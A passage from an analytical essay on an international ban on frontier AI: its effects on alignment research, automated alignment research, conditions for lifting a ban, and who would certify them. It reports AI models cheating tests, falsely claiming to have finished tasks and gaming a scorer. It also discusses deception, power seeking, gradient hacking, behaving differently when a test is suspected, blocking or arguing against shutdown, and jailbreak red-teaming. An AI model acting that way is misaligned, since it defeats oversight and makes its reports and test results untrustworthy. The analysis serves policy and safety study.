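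Many safety researchers might prefer to work on something else under a ban. Most of the recent growth in safety papers came from outside the dedicated safety organisations. Of 954 safety papers checked from 2026, only about 150 had support from a known safety organisation or funder. The researchers behind the rest may be following the interests of the wider field, and might move with the field into medical AI or robotics if work on frontier models stopped.

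MIRI's draft treaty could also make alignment a less attractive career. It suggests that American and Chinese officials interview people working in areas close to restricted research, and that inspectors monitor their employment. Auditors could work inside some organisations that used to do AI research. Alignment researchers would probably face this scrutiny because they need to understand how powerful AI works.

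Much of the field's funding depends on the industry that a ban would shrink. According to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, assuming that Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Anthropic has since done so, but its share price presumably reflects hopes for more powerful models, which a ban would prohibit.

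*Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Austin Chen, 2026) asks what would happen to safety funding if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value. Chen suspects that major donors outside the companies are also heavily invested in AI. One person he consulted suggested that losing their funding might not matter, because funding would be much less valuable in such a world. That is plausible if the crash happens because AI has stopped improving. After a ban, however, losing the funding would be a serious problem, because the danger would remain and governments would be waiting for the research.

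Governments could replace the money. Chen, Wen and Kirchner paid experienced researchers $150 an hour. At that rate, 600 people working 2,000 hours each would cost $180 million a year, not counting computers. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant almost that large, although $52 million of it depends on hiring and computing needs.

Scher and colleagues cite the precedent of the International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994 to give former Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work so that they wouldn't help other countries build weapons. A similar programme could pay former AI developers to work on alignment. The draft doesn't require one, so supporters of a conditional ban would have to negotiate it separately.

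### Behaviour that only stronger models show

Researchers may be unable to gather some evidence under a ban. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, two of whom work at Anthropic, note that some failures have no tests because they first appear in the most advanced models or seemed too minor to test for in weaker ones. Others may appear only when a model works on a task for days. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of gradient hacking, in which an advanced model would manipulate its own training. Researchers can't observe this in a model that isn't capable of it.

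More capable systems can also be easier to understand. A commenter on Soares's note gave the example of image recognition, where people can't make much sense of the visual patterns learned by small networks that recognize handwritten digits, but can interpret most of those learned by larger networks trained on photographs. The commenter guessed that many people at Anthropic believe researchers can't learn anything meaningful without models above some level of ability, and thought this was clearly true for some levels.

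Soares imagines a developer who wants to go up to the edge of danger and then stop, because there would be a real misaligned mind to study and the best scientists would finally pay attention. He replies that very little time would be left by then, because other developers would make the same discoveries, someone would publish or steal the important ideas, and some people would go ahead anyway.

This reply assumes an AI race. If governments could enforce a ban at any level of capability, they could let AI advance further first and give researchers better models to study. Scher and colleagues object that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so developers might pass the safe stopping point without noticing. Someone would also have to guard a dangerous model for as long as it existed.

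Researchers can study plenty of bad behaviour in existing models. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7, when given impossible coding tasks, tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks 29% of the time. In August 2026 Thinking Machines Lab offered researchers up to $50,000 each in computing credits for safety work on models that anyone can download (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026).

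A ban today would therefore leave researchers much better equipped than a ban in mid-2025 would have, when MIRI was drafting its treaty. They would still have no direct evidence of how an AI far more intelligent than people behaves. Without a ban, they would eventually get that evidence, but only once someone had built the kind of AI they are worried about.

### Which experiments MIRI's draft would block

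The draft's limits on computation would barely affect most small experiments. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's main study, each training run took about half an hour on a single Nvidia H200 chip, which is about as fast as an H100 for this purpose. At the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, each run used about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a five-thousandth of the 10²² FLOP at which developers must report a run. Even 1,600 such runs would together use less than a third of the reporting threshold.

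Larger experiments would run into several different restrictions.

| Research question | What researchers need | Position under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| How to reduce known failures, such as deception | Existing models and short training runs | Mostly unrestricted |
| How to catch sabotage by a hostile model | Existing models playing the saboteur | Mostly unrestricted |
| What happens inside a model | Existing models | Allowed, unless the findings would make powerful AI much easier to build |
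| Why training produces one kind of behaviour and not another | Theory and small models | The same |
| Whether a new, safer way of training works at scale | New runs above 10²² FLOP | Needs approval, and the method must be on the approved list |
| Whether safe behaviour survives long training on other tasks | Extensive further training of large models | Prohibited above 10²³ FLOP without an exemption |
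| Which failures appear only in stronger models | New models beyond the present frontier | Prohibited, because the runs would exceed 10²⁴ FLOP; exemptions are only for activities that officials consider safe |

The approved list is a particular problem for new ideas because runs above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques that the treaty's technical body has already accepted. Suppose someone invents a type of network whose goals are easy to read. They could test it on small models, but inspectors might not approve a larger test until they knew the method was safe, and the larger test might be the only way to find out. A well-run technical body could solve this by approving tests in small steps, since it can add techniques to the list.

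Officials can also pause an approved run if it shows worrying abilities or behaviour. This is sensible for most projects, but researchers might have started the run to study that behaviour. The draft lets the technical body's director exempt safety evaluations from the limits, but every member of the executive council has a veto. The council's first members would be the United States and China, and either might suspect the other of using safety research as cover for other work.

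The draft's rules on research into better training methods could affect work that uses hardly any computation. Another commenter on Soares's note pointed out that many methods of scalable oversight, which help people supervise AI work they can't easily check themselves, also make models more capable when they succeed. Theoretical research can also advance capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Learning Theory* aims to identify the factors that shape how AI systems learn and turn them into "levers of control". Someone who understood those factors might be able to train powerful AI with far fewer chips.

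Under the draft treaty, officials would classify restricted research as either controlled or prohibited. Researchers could continue controlled work if they shared it with the treaty's research office. The treaty would forbid even funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work. This secrecy would make it hard for research groups to build on each other's results. Alignment research would therefore have a much better chance of maturing if governments classified most of it as controlled early on and set up secure places where researchers could share it.

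### Having AI do the research

The main alternative to a long ban is automated alignment research, in which AI systems do much of the work to make later systems safe. Chen and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that this can work. They had Claude Opus 4.8 act as the researcher and try to correct ten common failures in small open models.

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
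| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request hidden in a trick prompt |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions planted in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes secret or harmful steps to gain an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | States something it privately treats as false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group influence what it writes |
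| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flaw in the measure of success |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, four AI agents surveyed existing research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each chose a method, wrote a short paper explaining it and submitted the code to an AI monitor. If the monitor approved it, the agent trained the small model and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents could see one another's results and build on them.

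The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The agents had to improve on three to five tests at once. The overall score was a geometric mean, which fell to zero if any test showed no improvement. Chen and colleagues kept one test hidden from the agents to see whether the models had really changed or only learned to pass the visible tests.

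The leading method beat the untreated model on the hidden test for all ten failures, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. But the gains were far from complete. On sycophancy, for example, the full system achieved between 23% and 29% of the possible improvement in two comparison runs.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 researchers who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. The researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

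The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers had to submit an idea without testing or improving it, while the agents' best result was the highest of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct contest. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, so a laboratory could afford far more attempts with them than with human researchers.

In a further experiment, closer to what AI companies might want to do, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, its best version of the model scored 65% on an audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. It used only about 2,400 training examples.

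Scher and colleagues wrote before these results, but their objections mostly concern harder problems. They expect early human-level AIs to struggle to align a superintelligence quickly. More capable AIs would have a better chance, but building them would be more dangerous. The AIs doing this research would also have to be aligned already, or people would have to get honest work out of systems with different goals. Scher and colleagues think both are unlikely and that it would be hard to be confident of either.

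The August study answers these objections only in part. It shows that AI can reduce failures that people already know how to measure, but nobody has a test for whether a superintelligence is safe. Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 produced a reported result, but the agents did little to avoid detection.

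Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that automated research could go badly wrong even if the AIs doing it weren't trying to sabotage it. Developers train these AIs to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that survive will tend to be ones people don't notice, and they may look unlike human mistakes. For instance, an agent might give a file a name that reveals to the model being tested that it is in a test.

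Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five safety tests has a 20% chance of missing a misaligned system. If the tests fail independently, all five will miss it in about one case in 3,000. But if half of each test's failures come from an assumption that all five share, they will all miss it in about one case in ten. AI researchers with the same training are especially likely to share assumptions, so thousands of their studies might provide much less evidence than they appear to.

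A ban could make automated alignment research safer. The usual plan is for each generation of AI to help align the next, and to do more of the work each time. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on Bowkis and colleagues' paper and is now chief scientist of Resolution, told 80,000 Hours that he expects this plan to become much harder to check once models pass human intelligence, because people will no longer be able to tell whether the models' work is good. A ban could stop development before that point and give researchers years to use existing models and check the results. Reed, who interviewed Irving, reports that he thinks governments should slow the race now.

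But a model that can do years of useful alignment research can probably also help someone build a more powerful AI, and MIRI's draft leaves existing models in general use. It might be safest to let only licensed laboratories use the most capable models for research. This would slow alignment research, but much less than banning those models altogether.

### Proving theorems and choosing what to prove

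Mathematics offers a way to use AI systems as researchers without having to trust them. By late 2026, AI systems were solving long-standing mathematical problems and writing some of the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

If AI systems can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, they may be able to shorten some of the slow theoretical work that Soares describes. A computer can check a proof whether or not the AI that wrote it is honest. Bowkis and colleagues call proving a theorem a "crisp" task, because experts can agree on whether someone has succeeded.

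Resolution is betting partly on this combination. It plans to pursue several theoretical and experimental approaches, any of which could fail, and to automate much of the work. Its founders believe theory makes automation more useful because it helps researchers judge which directions to follow. AI systems can produce far more ideas than people can read, so a theory that quickly ruled out most of the bad ones would save a lot of time.

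But Lean can only check that a proof establishes the statement someone wrote down. Suppose researchers want an AI that lets people turn it off, and they prove that it will always shut down when someone presses a button. An AI that stopped anyone from reaching the button would satisfy the theorem. The researchers could add a rule against blocking the button, but the AI might still persuade people not to press it. The researchers would then have to define acceptable influence, and a proof checker couldn't verify that their definition was right.

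Proofs about learning have a similar weakness. A theorem might show that a certain kind of training produces an honest model, provided the model later faces situations similar to those in training. An AI could perhaps prove this in an afternoon, but whether a superintelligence would face similar situations is an empirical question, and it would probably face many that nobody had thought of. For this reason, one commenter on Soares's note said that deduction can't settle whether a system is aligned, although theorems about simpler questions might help people understand how alignment works. A proof could therefore support a decision to lift the ban but couldn't justify it alone.

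Unlike mathematicians trying to prove a famous conjecture, who start with a precise statement, alignment researchers would first have to find the right statements. They would probably need the extra years most for this. AI could help by quickly working out what a proposed definition implies, including cases where it permits something terrible, but people would still have to recognise those cases and decide what they had meant to ask for.

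## What would have to be shown before the ban is lifted

People who want to ban advanced AI disagree about when, or whether, to lift the ban. Some would wait until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe, some would wait until a government agency has written rules, and some would never lift it.

### What each proposal waits for

The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition "not lifted before" there is scientific consensus and public support, in the wording reproduced in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026). These are minimum requirements, so a signatory could accept that both had been met and still want to wait for something else. The statement does not specify how many scientists make a consensus or which countries' publics have to agree.

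MIRI's list is longer but more tentative. Scher and colleagues suggest the conditions might include an alignment field with a years-long record of solving problems, an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. World leaders might add others, such as a solution to mass unemployment. Because the conditions include a monitored project, MIRI's ban would probably give way to supervised development rather than a return to open competition between companies. Changing the treaty's articles requires a consensus of its executive council, so the United States or China could keep the ban in place regardless of the evidence.

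In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes capping training at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit, and also capping how fast a system can run. An international agency could lower the caps as training methods improved, or raise them if that were safe to "say the level of provable safety guarantees". Aguirre says any decision to build something more powerful than people should come after a global discussion, and with a deep scientific understanding of AI.

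Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 with separate rules for superintelligence and other advanced AI. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban developing any AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. Only a new law could lift that ban. Work on other advanced AI would stop until a new federal regulator was running and had clear rules and a process for reviewing models.

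The regulator could meet that condition by writing its rules, which might take a year or two, even if researchers made no progress in alignment or in understanding AI. Evidence about safety would matter afterwards, because developers would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, as Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

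However, ending the pause might not make many more systems legal. The magazine Reason points out that the bill also bans any system with one of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The bill's sponsors have said that today's models can automate such research. An AI that could do years of alignment work would probably have this trait too, so the bill could permanently ban one of the main tools for making superintelligence safe.

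In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had already proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, it would last until Congress passed an AI law that "expressly terminates the moratorium". Congress would decide for itself whether the law made people safe enough.

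| Proposal | What would end the restriction | Does it require progress in alignment? |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | At least scientific consensus and strong public support | Yes, enough to convince scientists |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Possibly a record of solved problems, agreed methods, misuse controls and a monitored global project | Yes |
| Cap of 10²⁷ FLOP on training | Safety guarantees close to mathematical proof | Yes |
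| Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence | Only a new law | No condition stated |
| Sanders–Casar pause on other advanced AI | A working regulator with rules and model reviews | No |
| Data centre moratorium | A law that expressly ends it | No |

### Seven kinds of condition

Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, compares the options more systematically in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). Finke imagines that China and the members of NATO agree to cap training computation, while some country outside the agreement has a smaller but real ability to develop frontier AI. In this scenario, no member can switch off another's chips, so members comply mainly to protect their reputations.

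Finke grades each kind of condition on four qualities:

- **Accuracy:** whether meeting the condition really shows that the risks are under control, even if companies try to meet it by any means available.
- **Verifiability:** whether every country can tell that someone has met it.
- **Sovereignty:** whether a country can still leave if it changes its mind about AI.
- **Precedent:** whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

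He tentatively ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed end date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
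| A global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be written later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

"Preparedness" covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI. It is the only condition that gets a high grade for accuracy, but its grade for verifiability is lower, so no condition gets a high grade for both.

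A condition for lifting the ban should be easy to verify and should show that superintelligence is safe to build, but these goals conflict because safety is hard to observe. A fixed end date is easy to verify but provides no evidence of safety, and developers who expect the ban to end then can spend its last years preparing a rush of new training runs. "Superintelligence is now safe to build" is the right condition in principle, but American and Chinese experts could disagree about whether the same evidence satisfied it.

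Governments could choose a measurable stand-in for safety, such as requiring a model to refuse 99.9% of a list of harmful requests. Inspectors could check that in a day, but a company could train its model on very similar requests until it passed. With billions of dollars at stake, companies would work hard to meet whatever condition the treaty contained, and people who wanted the ban to continue might work just as hard to stop them.

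The condition on incidents shows the problem well. Finke cites a database that counted 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. A fall to zero would mostly be evidence about the weaker models that the ban allowed. Someone could also cause an incident on purpose to keep the ban in force. Finke acknowledges both points, so his medium grade for accuracy seems generous.

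A single global project would remove the pressure to race, and everyone could see whether it existed. But its managers would still have to decide when it was safe to train a more powerful system. If the treaty required a particular country to join, that country could keep the ban in place by refusing.

Finke suggests asking a council of experts to judge preparedness. The council might estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement, and recommend ending it if that would add little risk. (His sentence has the comparison the other way round, presumably by mistake.) Or governments could give the council a list of unsolved problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, and raise the limit once researchers had solved them. It's easier to agree on whether a listed problem has been solved than on the chance of extinction, but the list might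 leave out the most important problem.

MIRI's years-long record of success has a similar weakness. One simple formula, Laplace's rule of succession, starts with no information about how often attempts succeed. After n successes and no failures, it gives:

chance that the next attempt succeeds = (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

If researchers had solved, say, 20 alignment problems in a row, the chance of solving the next would be 21 ÷ 22, or about 95%, by Laplace's rule of succession. Reaching 99.9% would take 998 successes in a row. The rule assumes that the next problem resembles the earlier ones, but aligning the first superintelligence might be much harder than anything researchers had tried before.

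### Five years to write the conditions

Finke leaves the technical conditions open and recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society, and the signatories would have to accept them. If the signatories couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

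Waiting to write the conditions would let people see how the restrictions affected safety research before they committed to a test. But extending the ban also requires agreement, so a country that wanted to resume AI development could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and let the ban expire after five years. Finke suggests that a smaller group of signatories could approve the conditions, which would make this harder.

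Under MIRI's draft, by contrast, disagreement keeps the ban in place, because it continues until the executive council agrees to change it. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. They prefer an agreement that allows a long halt, since leaders can still shorten it if the problem turns out to be easier than expected.

The two plans also differ on withdrawal. Finke chose a notice period of four months because that's about the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. If a country outside the agreement started building one, a member could leave in time to stay ahead of it. MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice, and the departing country would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. Finke's clause would probably persuade more countries to join, but it would let a country leave out of fear of a rival,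 without any evidence that AI had become safer.

### Proofs, attackers, explanations and safety cases

Researchers can only test systems that exist, but the decision to lift a ban concerns stronger systems that nobody has built. Finke discusses conditions based on mathematical guarantees, resistance to attack and full explanations of a model, but considers none of them sufficient on its own.

*Provably Safe Systems* (2023), by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, is an example of the mathematical approach. It proposes extracting the algorithms that a neural network has learned, then proving that they meet a safety requirement. One condition for lifting the ban might be the development of provably safe systems that could deliver much of the economic benefit of unrestricted AI. Aguirre writes that people can already prove simple properties of short programs, and he hopes AI will extend this to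 much longer ones. One possible target for such proofs is a wrapper, a program that surrounds a model and controls what the model can do.

A proof about a wrapper might apply unchanged to a stronger system. A wrapper that blocks every network connection a person hasn't approved will do so however clever the model inside is. But the proof would assume that the hardware works as described, and it couldn't stop the model from persuading someone to approve a connection. A stronger system would be better at finding such gaps. A proof about the algorithms inside one network would carry over less well, because researchers would have to extract and check the next network's algorithms from scratch.

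Testing with paid attackers is much closer to current practice. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which Finke uses as an example, testers with strong incentives spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful output. They often succeeded in individual test cases, but none found a method that worked on all ten. The developers then opened the challenge to the public, and within five days several people had found methods that did.

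A system that resists every attack in testing may still be vulnerable. If successful attacks happen at a constant rate and testers see none in T hours, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ T per hour, at 95% confidence. After 3,000 hours, that is one success per 1,000 hours. At that upper limit, attackers who spent a million hours on the system, an illustrative figure, would succeed about 1,000 times.

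Passing a much longer test would show that the safeguards could resist people who wanted to misuse the system, but it would reveal little about whether they could resist a superintelligence with its own goals, which might attack them from the inside using methods no human tester had thought of.

Interpretability researchers hope to explain a model completely by listing the concepts, or "features", that it uses to produce its output. Finke suggests requiring, before the ban is lifted, a capable model whose outputs people can explain with a complete list of understandable features. Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure whether a list is complete, and a dangerous plan could depend on a small part of the model that the list left out.

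A complete explanation of how a model works would be strong evidence about that model. A more powerful model would need a new explanation, and might use concepts that people find hard to understand. If the method had worked on many generations of models, researchers would have good reason to expect it to work on a slightly stronger one. But they could use it only after training had begun, when the system might already be dangerous, so they would need to inspect the model repeatedly during training and be ready to stop.

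Developers could bring all this evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aguirre proposes that developers write safety cases, independent groups audit them, and regulators set stricter requirements for more capable systems. For the most dangerous systems, developers would have to provide guarantees before they started training. Aguirre defines a guarantee as a numerical probability that something will happen, together with a reason to believe the number.

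It would be hard to show that a superintelligence is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Engineers can estimate how often a machine part fails by running many copies of it, but nobody can test superintelligences that way. A developer can argue that a weak model lacks the ability to cause a disaster, but that argument doesn't work for a superintelligence. The developer would have to rely on proofs, explanations and experience with weaker systems. Writing out the argument for safety would at least force the developer to state why evidence from those systems should still apply.

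### When a model suspects a test

Behavioural tests put a model in a situation where it could do something harmful and record what it does. Recent models sometimes write that they suspect they are in a test. This doesn't prove that they behave differently as a result, but a model hiding its goals would have a reason to behave well whenever it suspected a test.

Suppose, as an illustration, that a model behaves well in 1,000 tests. If it treats tests like real situations, researchers can be 95% confident that it would misbehave less than about 0.3% of the time. But if it suspected a test in 960 of the 1,000, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and they're consistent with misbehaviour in up to about 7% of such situations. The true figure could be higher if the model sometimes suspected a test without mentioning it.

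Any plan that uses tests to decide when to raise the limits is less reliable if models can recognise the tests and behave differently during them. Under MIRI's draft treaty, a technical body can test newly trained models and use the results to judge whether the thresholds need to change. A more capable model would probably be better at recognising those tests, so good behaviour would become weaker evidence of safety as models became more dangerous. Researchers could try to make the tests more realistic. They could also look inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test and see whether removing them changes its behaviour, but they would need to know they had found the right signs.

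### Why enhanced people or emulations wouldn't be enough

None of the lifting conditions described here mentions enhanced people or brain emulations. Aguirre even cites limits on human bioengineering as a precedent for limits on AI. Yudkowsky and Soares do want to wait for enhanced people, but expect them to need years or decades to solve alignment. If the ban ended when the first enhanced researchers started work, companies with ordinary staff could start building superintelligence too, and would probably finish first.

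Governments would need evidence that the enhanced researchers were unusually good at recognising mistakes. Examiners could give them alignment proposals with hidden flaws and count how many they accepted. To show with 95% confidence that they accepted fewer than one flawed proposal in a thousand, the researchers would have to reject about 3,000 in a row. Even then, the test could include only flaws that the examiners understood. It might also help to have the researchers predict the results of difficult experiments in other sciences and see how often they were confident and wrong.

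Their solution would then have to pass the same tests as anyone else's. Ordinary experts might not be able to follow all of it, so they would need a way to avoid simply trusting its inventors. They could ask for computer-checked proofs of the mathematical parts and pay a separate group of enhanced people, with different training and no stake in the project, to look for mistakes. Agreement between the groups would be reassuring, but less so if their brains or education gave them the same blind spots.

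An emulation would need further tests of whether it was faithful to the original person. Its operators could compare its decisions with those the person made in life, including decisions involving temptation or conflicts of loyalty. They would have to run it for months or years, because errors in how it learned might slowly change its values. They could restore a saved state to repeat a test without the emulation remembering the first attempt. They would have to repeat the tests after speeding the emulation up or trying to make it smarter. They would also have to show that nobody could steal it.

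Passing these tests might justify licensing one group of enhanced or emulated researchers to run experiments that remained illegal for everyone else. Letting other people build superintelligence would require separate evidence about the group's methods.

### Lifting the ban in steps

Finke expects countries to raise the limit on computation gradually. Large enough increases would amount to ending the agreement. Raising the limit in steps, rather than lifting the ban all at once, lets researchers study each new generation of models before anyone trains the next, and stop if their predictions turn out wrong.

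Suppose governments started at MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP and tripled it at each step. Seven steps would take them past Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷. With two years of testing after each step, the process would last 14 years.

Each increase in the legal limit on training computation could have a much larger effect than it appeared to, because training methods could improve as well. If they kept improving at the historical rate of about threefold a year, two years of progress would be equivalent to a ninefold increase in computation. Tripling the limit as well would make the total increase 27-fold. Governments would therefore have to keep control of research while they raised the limit, or base each increase on measured capabilities as well as FLOP.

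Lifting the ban in steps also relies on problems appearing while people can still correct them. A model might behave well at every step until it could overpower its developers, and only then reveal that its goals differed from theirs. Good results from the earlier steps would make people more confident just before the most dangerous one. Lifting the ban all at once would have the same problem, with even less chance to notice warning signs.

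Relaxing the ban could also be hard to reverse. Governments could restore the old limit after a bad result, but people would already know how to train the more powerful model, and someone might have copied it. A safer first step would be to let only one monitored project exceed the limit, in secure facilities, and to delay wider use until researchers had finished their tests.

Governments could also relax the rules for some kinds of AI and keep them for others. Aguirre considers AI most dangerous when it combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. A system that is strong in only one of these, such as a program that excels at a single scientific task, would not need permission for training, though regulators might ask for a safety case before its release. The strongest restrictions would stay in place for systems that combine all three, and people could still have many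 of the benefits of advanced AI.

### The case for never lifting it

Some people think no evidence should be enough. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024) that people can't fully control a superintelligence. If he is right, any test that seemed to show full control would be mistaken. But people accept imperfect control of many technologies, so the argument also has to show that the remaining risk could never be small enough. How small it would have to be is partly a moral question, since the people at risk would include everyone who had objected to taking it.

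Another argument is that a perfectly safe superintelligence could still be bad for people. Aguirre warns that superhuman AI could absorb so much of the economy and government that most people would lose their influence over the future. This could happen even if developers solved alignment, so no technical test would rule this outcome out. The *Statement on Superintelligence* partly addresses this by making public support, as well as scientific consensus, a condition for lifting the ban, so voters could reject such a world even if the AI were safe.

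In the 2025 version of the essay, Aguirre calls superintelligence inherently uncontrollable and wants to prohibit it now, but would leave later generations free to build more powerful AI if they have strong safety guarantees and a meaningful global dialogue. This is a weaker position than the one Finke attributes to Aguirre, that people should never develop certain levels of AI. Aguirre favours waiting because almost everyone could still enjoy the benefits later, while a mistake made in a hurry could be permanent.

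A permanent ban would also give companies no condition to aim at or manipulate, but it could still end. Congress could repeal the Sanders–Casar bill like any other law. Finke points out that, under international law, all the members of a treaty with no ending clause can agree to end it, and a fundamental, unforeseen change can sometimes justify leaving. None of this would require anyone to show that superintelligence had become safe, so someone who doubts that any evidence could be good enough might still prefer a ban with very demanding conditions to one with none.

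## Who would judge that the conditions are met

Even a well-written condition needs a certifier, a person or body that judges whether the evidence satisfies it. The certifier would have to decide whether to approve something nobody had tried before, while companies with billions of dollars at stake waited for the answer.

The table compares six candidates. The last two rows, on voters and enhanced people, each describe one plausible arrangement, because neither MIRI's draft nor Finke's plan gives either group a formal role.

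| Certifier | Who appoints it | What it decides | Who can block approval | How builders could capture it | How supporters of the ban could capture it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert council | Countries in the treaty | Whether the risk is low enough | Enough of its members, or governments if it only advises | Lobby for optimistic members | Lobby for pessimistic members |
| National regulator | That country's government | Whether a model meets national rules | The legislature or the courts | Offer officials jobs in industry | Write rules that no model can pass |
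| US–China executive council | The two governments | Any change to the treaty's limits | Either government | Persuade both leaders | Persuade one leader |
| Vote of all parties | Each government sends a delegate | Whether to accept proposed conditions | Any country, under a unanimity rule | Pressure or pay doubtful countries | Win over one country |
| The public | Nobody, though governments choose the question | Whether the risk is acceptable | A majority of voters | Advertise the cures AI might bring | Publicise an accident, or stage one |
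| Enhanced people | Whoever runs their project | Whether a solution is sound | The governments that license the project | Recruit people eager to build | Recruit people who will never be satisfied |

### Councils, regulators and governments

Experts are the obvious choice for a technical question, but they disagree so much about AI risk that a government could get either answer by choosing which ones to put on the panel. Some would also have a financial interest in the answer, because they owned shares in AI companies, hoped to work for one, or drew their salaries from research programmes that existed because of the ban.

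Finke expects governments to disagree with the council too. They might care more about unemployment than about rogue AI, or be more willing to take risks. They would see a binding verdict as a loss of sovereignty, which would make them less likely to join the treaty. They could more easily accept a council that only gave advice, but then someone else would decide whether the conditions were met.

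A national regulator would have clearer legal powers. Sanders and Casar propose a cabinet-level agency, advised by a board of AI experts, that would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. American presidents nominate the heads of such agencies, so one election could replace a cautious regulator with a permissive one. The agency would also answer only to Americans, although a mistake could kill people everywhere. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes the senator as saying that "people throughout the world must determine that future".

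MIRI's draft leaves the decision to the United States and China, at least at first. Their executive council appoints the Director-General of the treaty's technical body for four years and can dismiss that person early. The council's members fund the treaty's regular budget too, so a Director-General would be unlikely to publish a finding that both governments disliked. The council can invite other countries to its debates, but they have no vote, so most of the world would have to bear whatever risk the two governments accepted. Either government could also block approval for reasons unrelated to safety. A government that was behind in AI, for example, might keep the ban in place while it caught up in secret.

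The draft also lets the Director-General change the computation limits for thirty days, without prior approval, when "inaction poses a security risk". This power is presumably meant to tighten the limits, but the wording also allows raising them in response to a rival's secret project. In thirty days, about 78,000 H100 chips running at half their theoretical speed could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the normal ceiling. Either government could veto the change, so the clause is most dangerous if both want the limits raised.

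A vote of all parties would give smaller countries a say. But Finke's imagined treaty covers China and the 32 members of NATO, and unanimity is hard to get from 33 governments. If each independently had a 98% chance of approving a sound proposal, for example, all 33 would approve it only about half the time. A majority vote would prevent one country from blocking approval, but the outvoted countries would face a danger they had voted against. Finke also points out that lobbyists can organise around a vote on a known date.

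### How often a certifier would approve something unsafe

A certifier that is usually right could still approve mostly unsafe solutions. In the earlier example, 10% of the alignment proposals were sound, and researchers approved 90% of those and 20% of the rest. They judged 81% of the proposals correctly, but only a third of the ones they approved were sound.

Let p be the share of solutions that are sound, s the share of sound solutions that pass and f the share of unsound solutions that pass. Then:

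share of approved solutions that are sound = p × s ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

For 95% of approved solutions to be sound, the share of unsound solutions that judges approve (f) would have to fall from 20% to about 0.5%, or fewer than five in every 900. The required rate depends heavily on the share of proposed solutions that are sound (p), which nobody knows. The table keeps the share of sound solutions that judges approve (s) at 90%.

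| Share of solutions that are sound | Highest f if 95% of approvals must be sound | Highest f if 99% must be sound |
|---|---|---|
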